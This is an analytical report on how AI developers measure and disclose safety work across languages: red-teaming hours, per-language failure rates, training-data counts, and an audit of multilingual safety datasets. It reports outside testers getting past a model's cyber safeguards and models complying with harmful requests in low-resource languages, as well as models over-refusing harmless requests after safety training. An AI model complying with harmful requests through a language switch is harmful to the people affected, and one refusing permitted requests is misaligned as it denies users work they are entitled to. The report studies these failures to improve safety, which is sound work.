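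OpenAI publishes figures by language for some models, but readers could easily mistake them for safety results. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that sort content according to a safety policy the customer writes. The multilingual section of OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on these models uses MMMLU, a set of exam questions in 14 languages. The languages include Swahili and Yoruba, so the range is in one respect better than Anthropic's. But a model that can answer a physics question in Yoruba may still miss a threat written in Yoruba. The exam results show that the models understand Yoruba well enough to be worth testing on safety, and a customer who wants to filter Yoruba posts would still have to run that test.

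### Earlier results from Meta and DeepSeek

Two older publications disclosed more in some respects. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) charted how often the largest Llama 3 model broke the rules and how often it wrongly refused requests in each of eight languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. It also reported how much Meta's filter, Llama Guard, changed both rates in each language, a kind of result missing from Anthropic's cyber figures.

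Meta found that safety training in English did not readily carry over to other languages, and that some languages needed more examples of their own than others. This is evidence from a developer that the way safety data is divided among languages affects users, although it concerns a 2024 model, and safety training may carry over better in newer models.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek tested more languages, with fewer questions in each. According to the supplement to its 2025 *Nature* paper on the model DeepSeek-R1, it translated its safety test from Chinese and English into 50 languages, for a total of 9,330 questions. That is an average of fewer than 190 per language, compared with an estimated 8,000 answers per language in Anthropic's test. With 190 questions, a measured failure rate of 10 percent has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. A test of this size can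 reveal a language in which the model's safety has broken down, but it is too small to distinguish a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent. Anthropic's test can make that distinction, but it covers languages where a breakdown was never very likely.

The two approaches would work well together. A developer could screen every language it supports with a few hundred requests, then run the large test in the languages where the screening found problems.

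### Training data and red-teaming hours

Developers say far less about input measures. Anthropic states that it hires workers through data platforms to compare answers, evaluate safety and attack the model. In that statement, Anthropic mainly discusses fair pay and working conditions and doesn't say how many people do this work, for how long or in which languages.

Anthropic reports how long two outside testers spent trying to get past the safeguards that stop Opus 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one of the set tasks, with a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. 10a Labs spent around 16 hours and completed none. Anthropic doesn't state which languages the testers used.

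These 116 hours are a small part of the testing, and much of the exchange about cyberattacks is computer code. Still, the hours are the closest figure in Anthropic's card to what a report by language would need. If a contractor can report its hours to the company, it can presumably report the languages too. The figures would still omit automated attacks, which aren't naturally measured in hours. Gray Swan, another contractor, ran a program that made 150 attempts at each task.

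Google DeepMind reports that specialist teams outside the group developing the model did its manual red-teaming. The company gives the teams' broad findings for child safety and other content policies, but does not say how many hours they spent or which languages they tested.

OpenAI has published one sentence on the languages in GPT-6 Astra's training data. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of a model's training data, and the form includes a field for its linguistic characteristics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the data as "Multilingual, with strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages and others from around the world. That description could fit a dataset that is 60 percent English or one that is 95 percent English. It also covers all the training data, of which safety examples are a tiny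 part.

Meta had been more exact about Llama 3. In the same 2024 paper, it reported that about 3 percent of the examples in its main fine-tuning collection, which it used to turn the trained model into an assistant, were multilingual. This figure isn't for safety training data, and it combines all languages other than English. It still shows that a large developer could publish such a share and was willing to, even when it was small.

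### Promises to do more

In February 2026, developers from India and abroad adopted the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at a summit hosted by the Indian government. The two commitments are to share anonymised, aggregate information on how people use AI, as evidence for policy on jobs and skills, and to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures, particularly for the Global South.

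Both commitments come close to what a report on safety investment would need, but a company could keep them without publishing any of that information. Usage data broken down by language would supply the denominator of an allocation ratio, but a policy on jobs calls for a breakdown by occupation. The commitment on evaluations aims for AI systems to work well in Hindi and Tamil, so a company could meet it by adding exam questions in those languages, without testing whether a system would help a fraudster in Tamil. Pooled results like those for Opus 5 would arguably be enough too. Because this commitment concerns evaluations, it also leaves out training data and hours of red-teaming.

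In July the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a brief with more specific advice, including on reporting by language. The brief sets out three tiers of coverage, which is a sensible way to divide a limited budget because no developer can test a hundred languages as thoroughly as English. The tiers are useful to outsiders only if the developer publishes which languages are in each tier and what tests each tier gets.

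## Choosing the unit, the baseline and the standard of a fair share

Suppose that a developer supports English, Spanish, Hindi and Hausa, and that its testers spent 10,000 hours on red-teaming last year. The developer is fictional, but its figures make it easier to follow the decisions behind a report by language. The allocation ratio that Tonneau and colleagues calculated for moderators works for these hours too:

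(language's share of hours ÷ its share of conversations) ÷ (English's share of hours ÷ English's share of conversations)

For Spanish, that is (10 ÷ 25) ÷ (80 ÷ 50), or 0.25.

| Language | Share of conversations | Red-teaming hours | Hours per percentage point of conversations | Ratio to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 8,000 | 160 | 1 |
| Spanish | 25% | 1,000 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Hindi | 20% | 900 | 45 | 0.28 |
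| Hausa | 5% | 100 | 20 | 0.13 |

Relative to use, Spanish got a quarter as much testing as English, and Hausa got an eighth. But if the developer halved its hours of English testing and changed nothing else, the other three ratios would double without making anyone safer, so the report needs to show the hours beside the ratios.

Before producing the table, the developer had to assign each conversation and each hour to a language. Different assignments would have changed the ratios considerably.

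### Languages, dialects, scripts and countries

Country is often the easiest unit because companies already keep sales and user records by country, but it can hide differences between languages, as the case of Facebook in India showed. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) sorts countries by how much digital text exists in their dominant national language. It classes Angola, Cameroon and Chad as high-resource, presumably because Portuguese or French is an official language there, so a report by country could put a Hausa speaker in northern Cameroon in the same category as a Parisian. It classes Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource, although French is the official language there too.

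Language is a better unit for safety work, but the developer still needs to decide which languages to list. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) proposes that developers start with the EU's 24 official languages when they report what their models can do, and perhaps add regional languages and dialects later. For resistance to attack, it proposes requirements that cover every natural language from the start. The difference makes sense because attackers aren't limited to the languages a developer supports. A list of supported languages is therefore too short for testing harmful compliance, but it is reasonable for testing over-refusal, which mainly affects people who actually want to use the language.

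Some languages need a further division by dialect. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) compared how well question-answering systems handled spoken varieties of Arabic and Swahili. The systems performed similarly across the Arabic vernaculars, but worse on all of them than on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. For Swahili, they were about 10 percent less useful to coastal speakers in Tanzania than to speakers in Kenya. These systems are old and the test wasn't about safety, but if safety follows the same pattern, a developer would learn more from separating formal Arabic from spoken Arabic than from giving each Arab country its own row.

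Script matters where people write one language in two alphabets. Many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters, and a filter trained on Hindi in Devanagari, its standard script, may miss the same threat in Latin letters. *IndicTalk* (2026), a collection of 1.3 million computer-generated conversations, covers nine Indian languages in two scripts each and counts each script separately. A safety report could do the same by giving Hindi two lines, one for each script.

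### Conversations in more than one language

Conversations that mix languages are harder to assign. A user in Delhi might type "mera bank account password reset kaise karein", which means "how do I reset my bank account password". Four of the seven words are English, so a program that counts words would file the message under English. But the grammar is Hindi, and someone who knew only English couldn't follow the message.

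In the linguist Carol Myers-Scotton's 1993 model of this kind of sentence, one language, the matrix language, supplies the grammatical frame, and the other contributes content words such as nouns and verbs. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) used this model to produce artificial Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. It replaced some Hindi content words with English ones but kept the pronouns, postpositions and other function words, because changing them makes the text unnatural. A developer could similarly assign each message to the language of its function words. The message about the password would then count as Hindi.

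The rule would be steadier than counting words. In *IndicTalk*, the language changes at about 44 percent of the boundaries between words, and the average balance corresponds to roughly a 63/37 split of words between the two languages. Real messages may be less evenly mixed than generated ones, but many will be so close to half and half that changing one word could change which language has the majority.

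The rule also can't classify every conversation. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for mixed language, describes research on conversations in three languages, such as English, Bangla and Hindi, and on switching between Spanish and Portuguese or between standard and Egyptian Arabic. Closely related languages share many function words, so a program often can't identify which one supplies the grammar. The EU's rule for platforms, which uses the language of the offence, doesn't help because most conversations contain no offence. Some conversations will therefore have to go into a "mixed" row.

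These choices can change the ratios considerably. Suppose a quarter of the fictional developer's Hindi conversations are in Hinglish. If the developer counts them as English instead, Hindi's share of conversations falls from 20 to 15 percent and English's rises to 55. The Hindi ratio rises from 0.28 to 0.41 with no additional testing. The developer should at least use the same rule for hours as for conversations, so that Hinglish testing and Hinglish use are counted in the same row.

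### Work that protects several languages

Some safety work carries over between languages, so part of the 8,000 hours spent on English probably helped protect Hausa speakers too. How many of those hours should count toward Hausa depends on how much of the work carries over.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, measured the effect of refusal training in 12 European languages. They took two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model with refusals already disabled, then taught them to refuse again using examples in different languages. The smaller model complied with 54 percent of harmful requests in Latvian before this training, and with 6 percent after training on 2,889 English examples alone. In Slovenian, the larger model's compliance fell from 73 to 20 percent with the same English examples, but to 1.5 percent with examples in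 all 12 languages.

Carry-over also varies with the pair of languages and the direction. In the smaller model, training on Latvian alone left harmful compliance in English at 35 percent, far higher than the rate in Latvian after training on English. French examples protected Slovak better than Slovak examples did, with harmful compliance of 1.9 percent compared with 5 percent. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) offers a partial explanation. A model's safety behaviour depends on certain internal pathways, and languages that share more of them with a high-resource language start out safer. Those languages also lose more safety when researchers block the pathways.

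Hausa seems to share very little. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside three widely used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They averaged each model's internal state over harmful English prompts and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the English "refusal direction". They did the same for Hausa, Twi, Amharic and Swahili, then calculated how much of the English direction reappeared:

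retained share = (English direction · Hausa direction) ÷ (English direction · English direction)

The dot is a product that grows as two directions line up. A share of 100 percent would mean that the whole English signal was present in Hausa. For literal Hausa translations, the share was 1 percent in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and slightly below zero in Llama and Mistral. Most of the other languages also stayed under 10 percent. The exception was Swahili, which reached 27 percent in Llama but was negative in the other two models. Oppong and colleagues measured internal signals rather than answers, and larger models may do better. But the carry-over to Swahili differed so much between models of similar size that developers cannot take a standard rate of credit from someone else's research.

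Dividing shared work among languages by formula can raise a language's ratio without adding any work in that language. Suppose 4,000 of the fictional developer's English hours went into problems that have little to do with English, such as attacks written in computer code. If the developer divides those hours among the languages by share of conversations, English gets 6,000 hours in total, Spanish 2,000, Hindi 1,700 and Hausa 300. The ratios rise to 0.67 for Spanish, 0.71 for Hindi and 0.5 for Hausa. Hausa's ratio quadruples, although two-thirds of the hours credited to it contain no Hausa.

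It would be more honest to list shared work in its own row and describe what it includes. Without the description, the row would be as uninformative as YouTube's unexplained "language-agnostic" moderators. English testing that happened to help Hausa speakers would still be counted under English, and the benefit would appear in the Hausa test results.

### Speakers, users, conversations and expected harm

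The other half of the ratio is the baseline, which measures how much each language matters. One option is the number of speakers, which outsiders can look up and the developer can't influence. But speaker counts include many people without internet access and count bilingual people twice. Access alone makes a large difference. Microsoft estimates in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) that 12 percent of Zambia's population used AI, compared with 34 percent of Zambians with internet access. The figures for Pakistan were 10 and 33 percent.

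Speaker counts also raise the question of whether a language with ten times the speakers should count ten times as much. Blasi and colleagues made this an explicit choice. They raise each language's number of speakers, n, to a power τ (tau) and divide by the total:

weight of a language = n^τ ÷ (sum of n^τ over all languages)

Weight is proportional to the number of speakers when τ is 1 and equal for all languages when τ is 0. In their analysis, the priorities for improvement were Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish with τ at 1, languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba at an intermediate value, and small indigenous languages such as North Sami at values closer to 0. A developer can also apply the formula to conversations. Hausa's 5 percent share would become 12 percent with τ at 0.5 and 25 percent with τ at 0.

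A count of users comes closer to the developer's responsibilities, but a person may use more than one language. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) classified users of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot by the language they used most. By that method, a Nigerian with twelve conversations in English and eight in Hausa is an English user, and the Hausa conversations aren't reflected in the count. Counting conversations includes them and gives more weight to heavy users, which is reasonable for safety because they have more chances to receive a bad answer.

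Many of the available figures aren't broken down by language. Anthropic publishes an index that divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2 in 2025, but the index doesn't show how much of that use was in Hindi or Hausa.

Expected harm is the baseline that matters most and the hardest one to calculate. In its simplest form it is:

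conversations × share with a dangerous request × failure rate × damage per failure

If the fictional developer's model fails ten times as often in Hausa as in English, and the other terms are equal, Hausa's 5 percent of conversations produce as much harm as English's 50 percent. But the developer learns failure rates by testing, so it knows least about the languages it has neglected. The formula also leaves out over-refusal, and attackers who switch to Hausa only to get around the safeguards may be too few to affect the conversation count. Conversations are probably the best baseline for a first report, as long as the developer doesn't treat them as a measure of need.

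### Why measured use understates need

People who get poor answers in their own language may switch to English or stop using the chatbot. Either way, that language's share of conversations shrinks, and the developer appears to need less safety work in it.

Daepp and Slaughter found signs of the switch to English in 686,722 Copilot conversations from April to September 2024. English was the main language of more users in Asia and Africa than the share of people who know it would suggest, and generally of fewer in Europe and the Americas. Other languages were little used unless models scored around 65 or higher in them on a multilingual exam. Arabic, for example, was used less than a hundredth as much as English. Models averaged 41 across five African languages, and African languages were almost absent from the conversations.

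People may write in English for reasons other than poor service in their own language. Schoolwork was the most common use in two-thirds of countries, especially poorer ones, and many African schools teach in English. A pupil in Kano may write to Copilot in English because the homework is in English. Models have also improved since 2024. Still, a pupil who does homework in English may prefer to ask about a private worry in Hausa.

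Misra and colleagues estimated how many people don't use AI because of their language. In countries whose main language is low-resource, about 10 percent of working-age people used AI in 2025, compared with 21 percent elsewhere. Differences in income, electricity, internet access and age explain most of that gap. After adjusting for these, they estimated that use in the low-resource-language countries would have been 12.1 percent without the language disadvantage. The evidence for this remaining gap isn't very strong, since two of their four statistical methods gave results just compatible with no effect. But the estimate also leaves out everyone who switched to English, because they still count as users.

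Suppose the fictional developer's Hausa speakers hold as many conversations in English as in Hausa but would prefer to hold them all in Hausa. Counted by preferred language, Hausa's share is then 10 percent and English's is 45 percent, and the Hausa ratio falls from 0.13 to 0.06. These users benefit from English safety work when they write in English, so they are less exposed than the lower ratio might suggest. The developer could estimate the hidden demand by asking a sample of users which language they prefer, or by comparing the language of users' conversations with their phones' language settings.

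A developer that sets next year's testing hours by this year's conversations can make the problem worse. Less testing in Hausa leads to worse answers, which lead to fewer Hausa conversations and then even less testing. Revenue can also lead developers to test less in such languages. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers on it better than the number of speakers did. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) likewise finds that investment in language technology doesn't match present needs.

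### What counts as a fair share

**Proportion to use.** The simplest standard is to spend in proportion to the number of conversations in each language. A Hindi conversation then gets as much protection as an English one, the developer can't favour its home market, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Under this standard, the fictional developer would have spent 5,000 hours on English, 2,500 on Spanish, 2,000 on Hindi and 500 on Hausa, so 3,000 of its English hours should have gone to the other languages. That shortfall is striking because proportional spending favours large languages more than most of the usual standards do.

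But proportional spending isn't necessarily efficient. Testers who have spent 8,000 hours on English will probably find fewer new faults in the next hour than testers who have spent 100 hours on Hausa. *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap* (Mukherjee and Mathew, 2026) also argues that spending in proportion to user numbers entrenches existing exclusion and leaves small, vulnerable communities at risk. Mukherjee and Mathew, who both work on policy or safety at online platforms, would rather judge a company by what its users can do than by what it spends.

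**Equal outcomes.** On this view, every user should get the same quality of refusals, whatever that costs, because a teenager in Kano who gets instructions for self-harm is in as much danger as one in Chicago, however few people write to the chatbot in Hausa. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits discrimination on grounds of language, and Kanepajs and colleagues argue that a model which fails basic safety standards in some languages could breach it. The Charter mainly binds public authorities, so this legal argument is stronger as a reason for regulation than as a claim against a developer.

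Readers can't tell from the fictional developer's hours whether it meets this standard, because even equal hours wouldn't guarantee equal safety. In one experiment, Krasnodębska and colleagues gave their models the same number of examples in each of the 12 languages. The smaller model then complied with no harmful requests in Spanish but with about 9 percent in Slovak and Latvian. The larger model stayed below 1.5 percent in every language, so the equal split came close to equal safety only in that model. If the fictional developer gave each language 2,500 hours, Hausa's allocation ratio would be 10, but Hausa could still have the worst safeguards.

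To compare outcomes for filters, Mukherjee and Mathew suggest dividing the F1 score in each language by the English score. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, and they caution that the comparison only works when the models, tasks and test data are similar. F1 can also hide which kind of error a filter makes. A filter with 90 percent precision and 60 percent recall has the same F1 as one with 60 percent precision and 90 percent recall, but the first misses 40 percent of harmful messages, while 40 percent of what the second flags is harmless.

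Average scores can also mislead when languages are tested on tasks of different difficulty. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found that Haitian Creole ranked among the ten best-served languages by average score because it appeared only in one easy test. After they adjusted for difficulty, it ranked 34th. They prefer a standard of equal opportunity, which compares a model's score in a language with what models can currently achieve in that language. This standard helps show which developers are making an effort, but it is too lenient as a safety standard, because a Hausa speaker is no safer when every other model also does badly in Hausa.

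Strict equality can also make everyone worse off. Suppose one model fails on 1 percent of harmful requests in English and 5 percent in Hausa, and another fails on 6 percent in both. Only the second is equal, but it is worse in both languages. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, make a similar objection to equal accuracy. They recommend choosing the model with the best result in its worst language, a principle they take from the philosopher John Rawls.

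Concern for the worst-served language also supports a minimum level of safety work in every supported language. A developer that lists Hausa as supported invites people to rely on the product in Hausa, and those people have no way to check the safeguards themselves. Some of this work also doesn't shrink with the number of users. Krasnodębska and colleagues used 14 categories of harm, from violent crime to election fraud, and Hausa's 100 hours would allow about seven hours for each.

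Choudhury and Deshpande also prove that the model with the best worst-language score is the best choice if an opponent decides how much each language counts. This result suits safety particularly well because attackers can pick the language.

With a floor of 500 hours, the fictional developer would fail only on Hausa, and 400 more hours, or 5 percent of its English hours, would fix that. Such a small increase is a good reason to start with a floor, but a floor can't be the whole standard because Spanish and Hindi would pass with ratios below 0.3. A floor might also lead the developer to drop Hausa from the list while the model went on answering in Hausa. To prevent this, the floor should cover any language that people regularly use with the model and in which it gives usable answers. The coverage tiers in the Frontier Model Forum's brief could serve this purpose if the lowest tier came with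 a minimum.

**Priority by risk.** Mukherjee and Mathew would direct the next hour of safety work to the community at greatest risk. Their rule, written for content moderation, is R = f(Vulnerability, Service Impact). Vulnerability covers social instability, conflict and large numbers of young users. Service impact covers how much a community relies on the product and how badly the AI currently serves it. The case for the rule is that a failure does more damage in some places than in others, which an equal split ignores. For example, a false rumour about a neighbouring group is more dangerous during an armed conflict than in a quiet suburb.

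Hausa would probably score high on vulnerability, because many of its speakers live in northern Nigeria and Niger, where armed groups are active and the population is very young. Its score for service impact is less clear, because the service may be poor but few people rely on it yet. The result depends on how f combines the two scores, which Mukherjee and Mathew leave open. The developer might score Hausa 9 out of 10 for vulnerability and 3 for service impact, and Hindi 5 and 6. Hausa would then rank first if the scores were added (12 to 11), but Hindi would rank first if they were multiplied (30 to 27).

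The scores also describe communities rather than languages. Spanish speakers in Madrid and in Caracas face very different risks, so a single score for Spanish would be close to meaningless. A developer that sets its priorities this way would have to publish the scores for each community and explain how it combined them. Otherwise readers couldn't tell whether it put Hindi ahead of Hausa because of risk or because India is a bigger market.

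## Counting safety training data by language

Meta reported that about 3 percent of the examples in Llama 3's main fine-tuning data were multilingual. The share would have been different if Meta had counted words or hours of paid work. A developer that wants to break down its safety training data by language must first decide what to count. It also needs to explain where the examples came from, because a request written by a Hausa speaker and one machine-translated from English count equally toward the Hausa total.

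### Examples, tokens, judgments and hours

Suppose a developer has 9,000 English safety examples and 1,000 Hindi ones of similar content and length. Hindi's share of the data can range from 4 to 35 percent, depending on the unit used to count it.

| Unit | English | Hindi | Hindi share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Tokens, GPT-4o's tokenizer | 900,000 | 157,000 | 15% |
| Tokens, GPT-4's tokenizer | 900,000 | 478,000 | 35% |
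| Preference judgments | 27,000 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Annotator hours | 900 | 333 | 27% |

Examples are the easiest unit to understand, although a one-line request counts as much as a conversation of twenty messages.

A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, using a list it learned from mostly English text. A common English word is usually one token, while a word in a rarer script may be split into single characters or parts of characters. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compared 2,009 English sentences with professional translations into the languages of India. The Hindi versions needed 1.57 times as many tokens as the English on GPT-4o's tokenizer and 4.78 times as many on GPT-4's older one. Odia needed 5.01 times as many even on the newer tokenizer. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for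 Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) used about half of the same sentences and found a ratio of 1.59 for Hindi on GPT-4o's tokenizer.

A developer that changed tokenizers could see Hindi's share of tokens fall from 35 to 15 percent without removing any examples. Token counts also overstate the share of languages that a tokenizer encodes least efficiently, since an Odia sentence counts five times as much as its English original.

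Some published ratios can't correct for this because they compare words instead of sentences. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports a ratio of 7.36 for Amharic on GPT-4o's tokenizer, while Churchill and Skiena report 5.91. Somide divides tokens per word in Amharic by tokens per word in English, so the two results are consistent if the Amharic sentences have about a fifth fewer words than the English ones. Somide's ratios for Hausa (1.35) and Swahili (1.54) are also per word. A developer that reports tokens should name the tokenizer and divide by the ratio per sentence, which would convert the 157,000 Hindi tokens back to 100,000.

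The developer in the example had three people compare the model's answers to each English request but only one for each Hindi request, so Hindi's share of preference judgments drops to 4 percent. Hindi's share of hours is much higher because Hindi writers spend 20 minutes writing from scratch, while English writers spend six minutes editing a model's draft.

Hours are the closest measure of what the company spent, but some hours produce very little. In the interviews for *Think Outside the Data*, an industry practitioner described a company that gave Kenyan moderators content in Swahili dialects they didn't understand. Tamil researchers lost paid time checking whether text collected by software was in Tamil at all.

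Even an exact count of examples doesn't show how much each kind influenced the model, because developers can give some examples more weight in training. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, list the training data they used to test MSafeTemp, a multilingual safety dataset. Harmful requests with refusals made up 51 percent of the safety examples but 40 percent of the safety examples' total training weight. They made up only 9 percent of the preference pairs. A language model labelled the answers in all 58,272 pairs, so the preference data involved almost no annotator hours.

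Examples are probably the best main unit, with their weight in training and the hours of human work listed beside them.

### Where the examples come from

Native-authored examples are written in the language from the start by people who speak it. Culturally adapted examples begin in English, but a native speaker changes the names, the setting and sometimes the offence to fit local life. Human-translated examples keep the English content. Machine-translated examples are produced by software, and a native speaker may correct them. Synthetic examples are written by a language model, either directly in the language or in English for another program to translate.

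The differences matter most when people express harmful ideas indirectly. A Swahili researcher in *Think Outside the Data* recalled that people used "madoadoa", the Swahili word for spots, to spread hatred and violence around Kenya's 2007 election. By 2022 they had switched to a phrase from a popular song that means "I am not told what to do". Translating an English request to incite ethnic violence would not produce either expression. Machine translation can also be out of date. Kenyan researchers found that Google Translate tended to use old forms of Sheng, a fast-changing mixture of Swahili and English.

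Translated examples are still useful. Oppong and colleagues found that literal translations and culturally adapted prompts produced similar internal signals in a model when both were in the same language, though neither connected strongly to the signals for English. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a model may learn something about Hausa requests from a translated Hausa example that it would not learn from an English one.

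A report should give a count for each of these origins because otherwise the cheapest one will dominate the total. A developer with 200 native-authored Hausa examples and 50,000 machine-translated ones could truthfully claim 50,200. The report should also state separately whether native speakers reviewed the examples, since a well-corrected translation can be better than an original that only its author has read.

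### An audit of 20 public datasets

Developers' own safety data is mostly private, but many public datasets claim to cover a dozen or more languages. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) checked what such datasets held in Hausa, Swahili and French. They chose the three to represent low-, middle- and high-resource languages, though some researchers class Swahili as low-resource too.

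The researchers audited language slices, meaning the part of a dataset that is in one language. They found 25 slices across 21 resources: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. One resource was only a retest of another's prompts, which left 20 datasets. For each slice, they filled in 31 fields, such as who wrote the examples, how many there were and whether native speakers had reviewed them. They checked each dataset's paper first, then its online repository, then the files themselves. Two datasets that seemed to be written by native speakers turned out to be machine translations from English.

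They then rated each slice for six kinds of gap between what a dataset claims and what it offers in that language.

| Kind of gap | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the examples | severe | moderate | mild |
| Agreement between annotators | mixed | severe | moderate |
| Access and licence | severe | moderate | mild |
| Kinds of harm covered | severe | moderate | mild |
| Reuse of the same text | mild | severe | mild |
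| Measured translation quality | one result below standard | above standard | no comparison |

Agreement between annotators shows how far to trust the labels. The usual statistic, kappa, is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Only six of the 25 slices had their own kappa. The two for Hausa were fairly good, at 0.66 and 0.75, but one Swahili slice had 0.13. That slice came from one of the most carefully made datasets, for which Kenyan fact-checkers sorted passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech. Onuoha and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the categories rather than the fact-checkers.

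The access problems were worst in Hausa. One repository listed 17,150 labelled tweets in a folder that didn't exist. The paper for another dataset described 986 Hausa prompts, but the dataset's makers had released only 300.

To measure coverage, Onuoha and colleagues looked for native material on hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. French and Swahili each had some for four of the six, and Hausa had it only for hate speech and harassment. Swahili had no native material on self-harm or sexual content, but it had culturally adapted prompts for both. Hausa had translated prompts for sexual content and nothing on self-harm, whether native, adapted or translated. A developer that relied on these datasets could teach a model to recognise insults in Hausa but not hints of suicide.

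Swahili had native data on misinformation because Kenyan researchers had built a collection around an election. French had none, so scarcity doesn't explain every gap.

The Swahili slices also show how reuse inflates a total. The largest has 101,014 labelled items, but it merges three earlier collections of tweets that were already in the audit, either directly or through another dataset. Counting the items as new would have roughly quadrupled the apparent amount of Swahili data. The same pool of tweets appears in four datasets with different labels, so tests of a model on two of them are not independent.

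UbuntuGuard, a 2026 dataset, offers the clearest comparison of quality because it produced its Hausa and Swahili data in the same way. It used the same English questions and the same models to generate safety policies and conversations, then translated everything by machine. One native speaker per language checked 20 samples. UbuntuGuard set a pass mark of 70 on an automatic measure of translation quality. The Swahili policies scored 93.30 and the Hausa policies 66.37, but the released dataset includes the Hausa policies anyway. The Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the problem was with formal documents rather than Hausa in general. The dataset has 1,656 training items in Hausa and 1,899 in Swahili, and these counts don't reflect the difference in quality.

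Onuoha and colleagues had one person rate each slice and didn't measure agreement between raters, so the severity ratings are less reliable than the counts. They also found the datasets by following citations and probably missed some. They report that attacks spread over several messages work about as well in English as in African languages, even though English has far more native-authored conversations. This weakens their suggestion that a shortage of such conversations helps explain why the attacks still work in African languages.

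### A million prompts from 2,500

MSafeTemp, released in October 2026, shows that developers can now fill such gaps cheaply, at least in number of examples. Models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so Neuwinger and colleagues have a model replace the dangerous words in an English prompt with labelled blanks, such as "illicit substance", and translate the harmless template that remains. The model then fills the blanks in the new language with harmful terms, or with innocent ones to make a matching request that a chatbot should answer. A different model checks the results.

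In this way, 2,500 English prompts became 1.84 million in 44 languages, or about 42,000 per language. In about 5 percent of these prompts, the model filled the blanks with local groups, events or institutions, using notes on each culture that another model had checked. Counted by origin, nearly all of MSafeTemp is synthetic, and no native speaker wrote the culturally adapted part. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers judged a sample in 11 languages and agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 percent of the "harmless" ones.

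The local versions exposed different failures from the generic ones. One English test prompt is a request for a message encouraging students to bully a classmate. A small version of Olmo, an open American model, refused when the German version was about football fans harassing a referee, but complied when the request was to rally a real far-right movement against naturalised citizens. When the wording was otherwise the same, local and generic versions got models to comply about equally often. But only 40 to 45 percent of the requests that succeeded in either version succeeded in both.

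Neuwinger and colleagues then trained several small open models on the data, mixed with ordinary instructions, and tested them with prompts from a separate collection in 60 languages. The table gives the average rates for the models as released and after both stages of training, first on sample answers and then on preference pairs.

| Model | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
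|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 19.8% |

The training narrowed the gap with English. Before training, Olmo complied with 1.3 percent of harmful requests in English, 20 points below its average across languages. Afterward, the difference was under three points. Llama's gap fell from 6 points to 1.8, but it grew in relative terms because Llama's English rate dropped almost to zero.

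The change in over-refusal varied by model. It fell in both versions of Apertus, a Swiss open model, and barely changed in Llama, but Olmo went from refusing one harmless request in 37 to refusing one in five. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, given how often the experts disagreed with the "harmless" labels. On a separate over-refusal test, however, Llama's rate rose from 4.6 to 24.8 percent, although a grader judged about a fifth of that test's prompts to be harmful. Llama's score on school mathematics also fell, from 84 to 68.5 percent correct.

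### Whether data shares still matter

MSafeTemp is the best evidence for an objection to publishing each language's share of safety training data. If a small team can make 42,000 prompts in a language without native writers, a large count doesn't show much effort. A small count also doesn't show much danger if safety training carries over between languages.

On average, the training carried over to the 16 test languages that were not in the training data. Harmful compliance in those languages ended at most 1.2 points above the rate in the trained languages. The results for individual African languages are less reassuring.

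| Language | In training data | Apertus 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | yes | 13.9% → 1.4% | 20.3% → 1.0% | 16.8% → 2.6% |
| Yoruba | yes | 26.7% → 1.2% | 15.7% → 2.6% | 20.4% → 2.4% |
| Amharic | yes | 31.8% → 1.3% | 5.8% → 23.1% | 15.3% → 3.6% |
| Hausa | no | 11.1% → 6.9% | 19.4% → 6.0% | 8.7% → 3.6% |
| Zulu | no | 12.4% → 9.7% | 16.7% → 3.2% | 26.9% → 6.4% |
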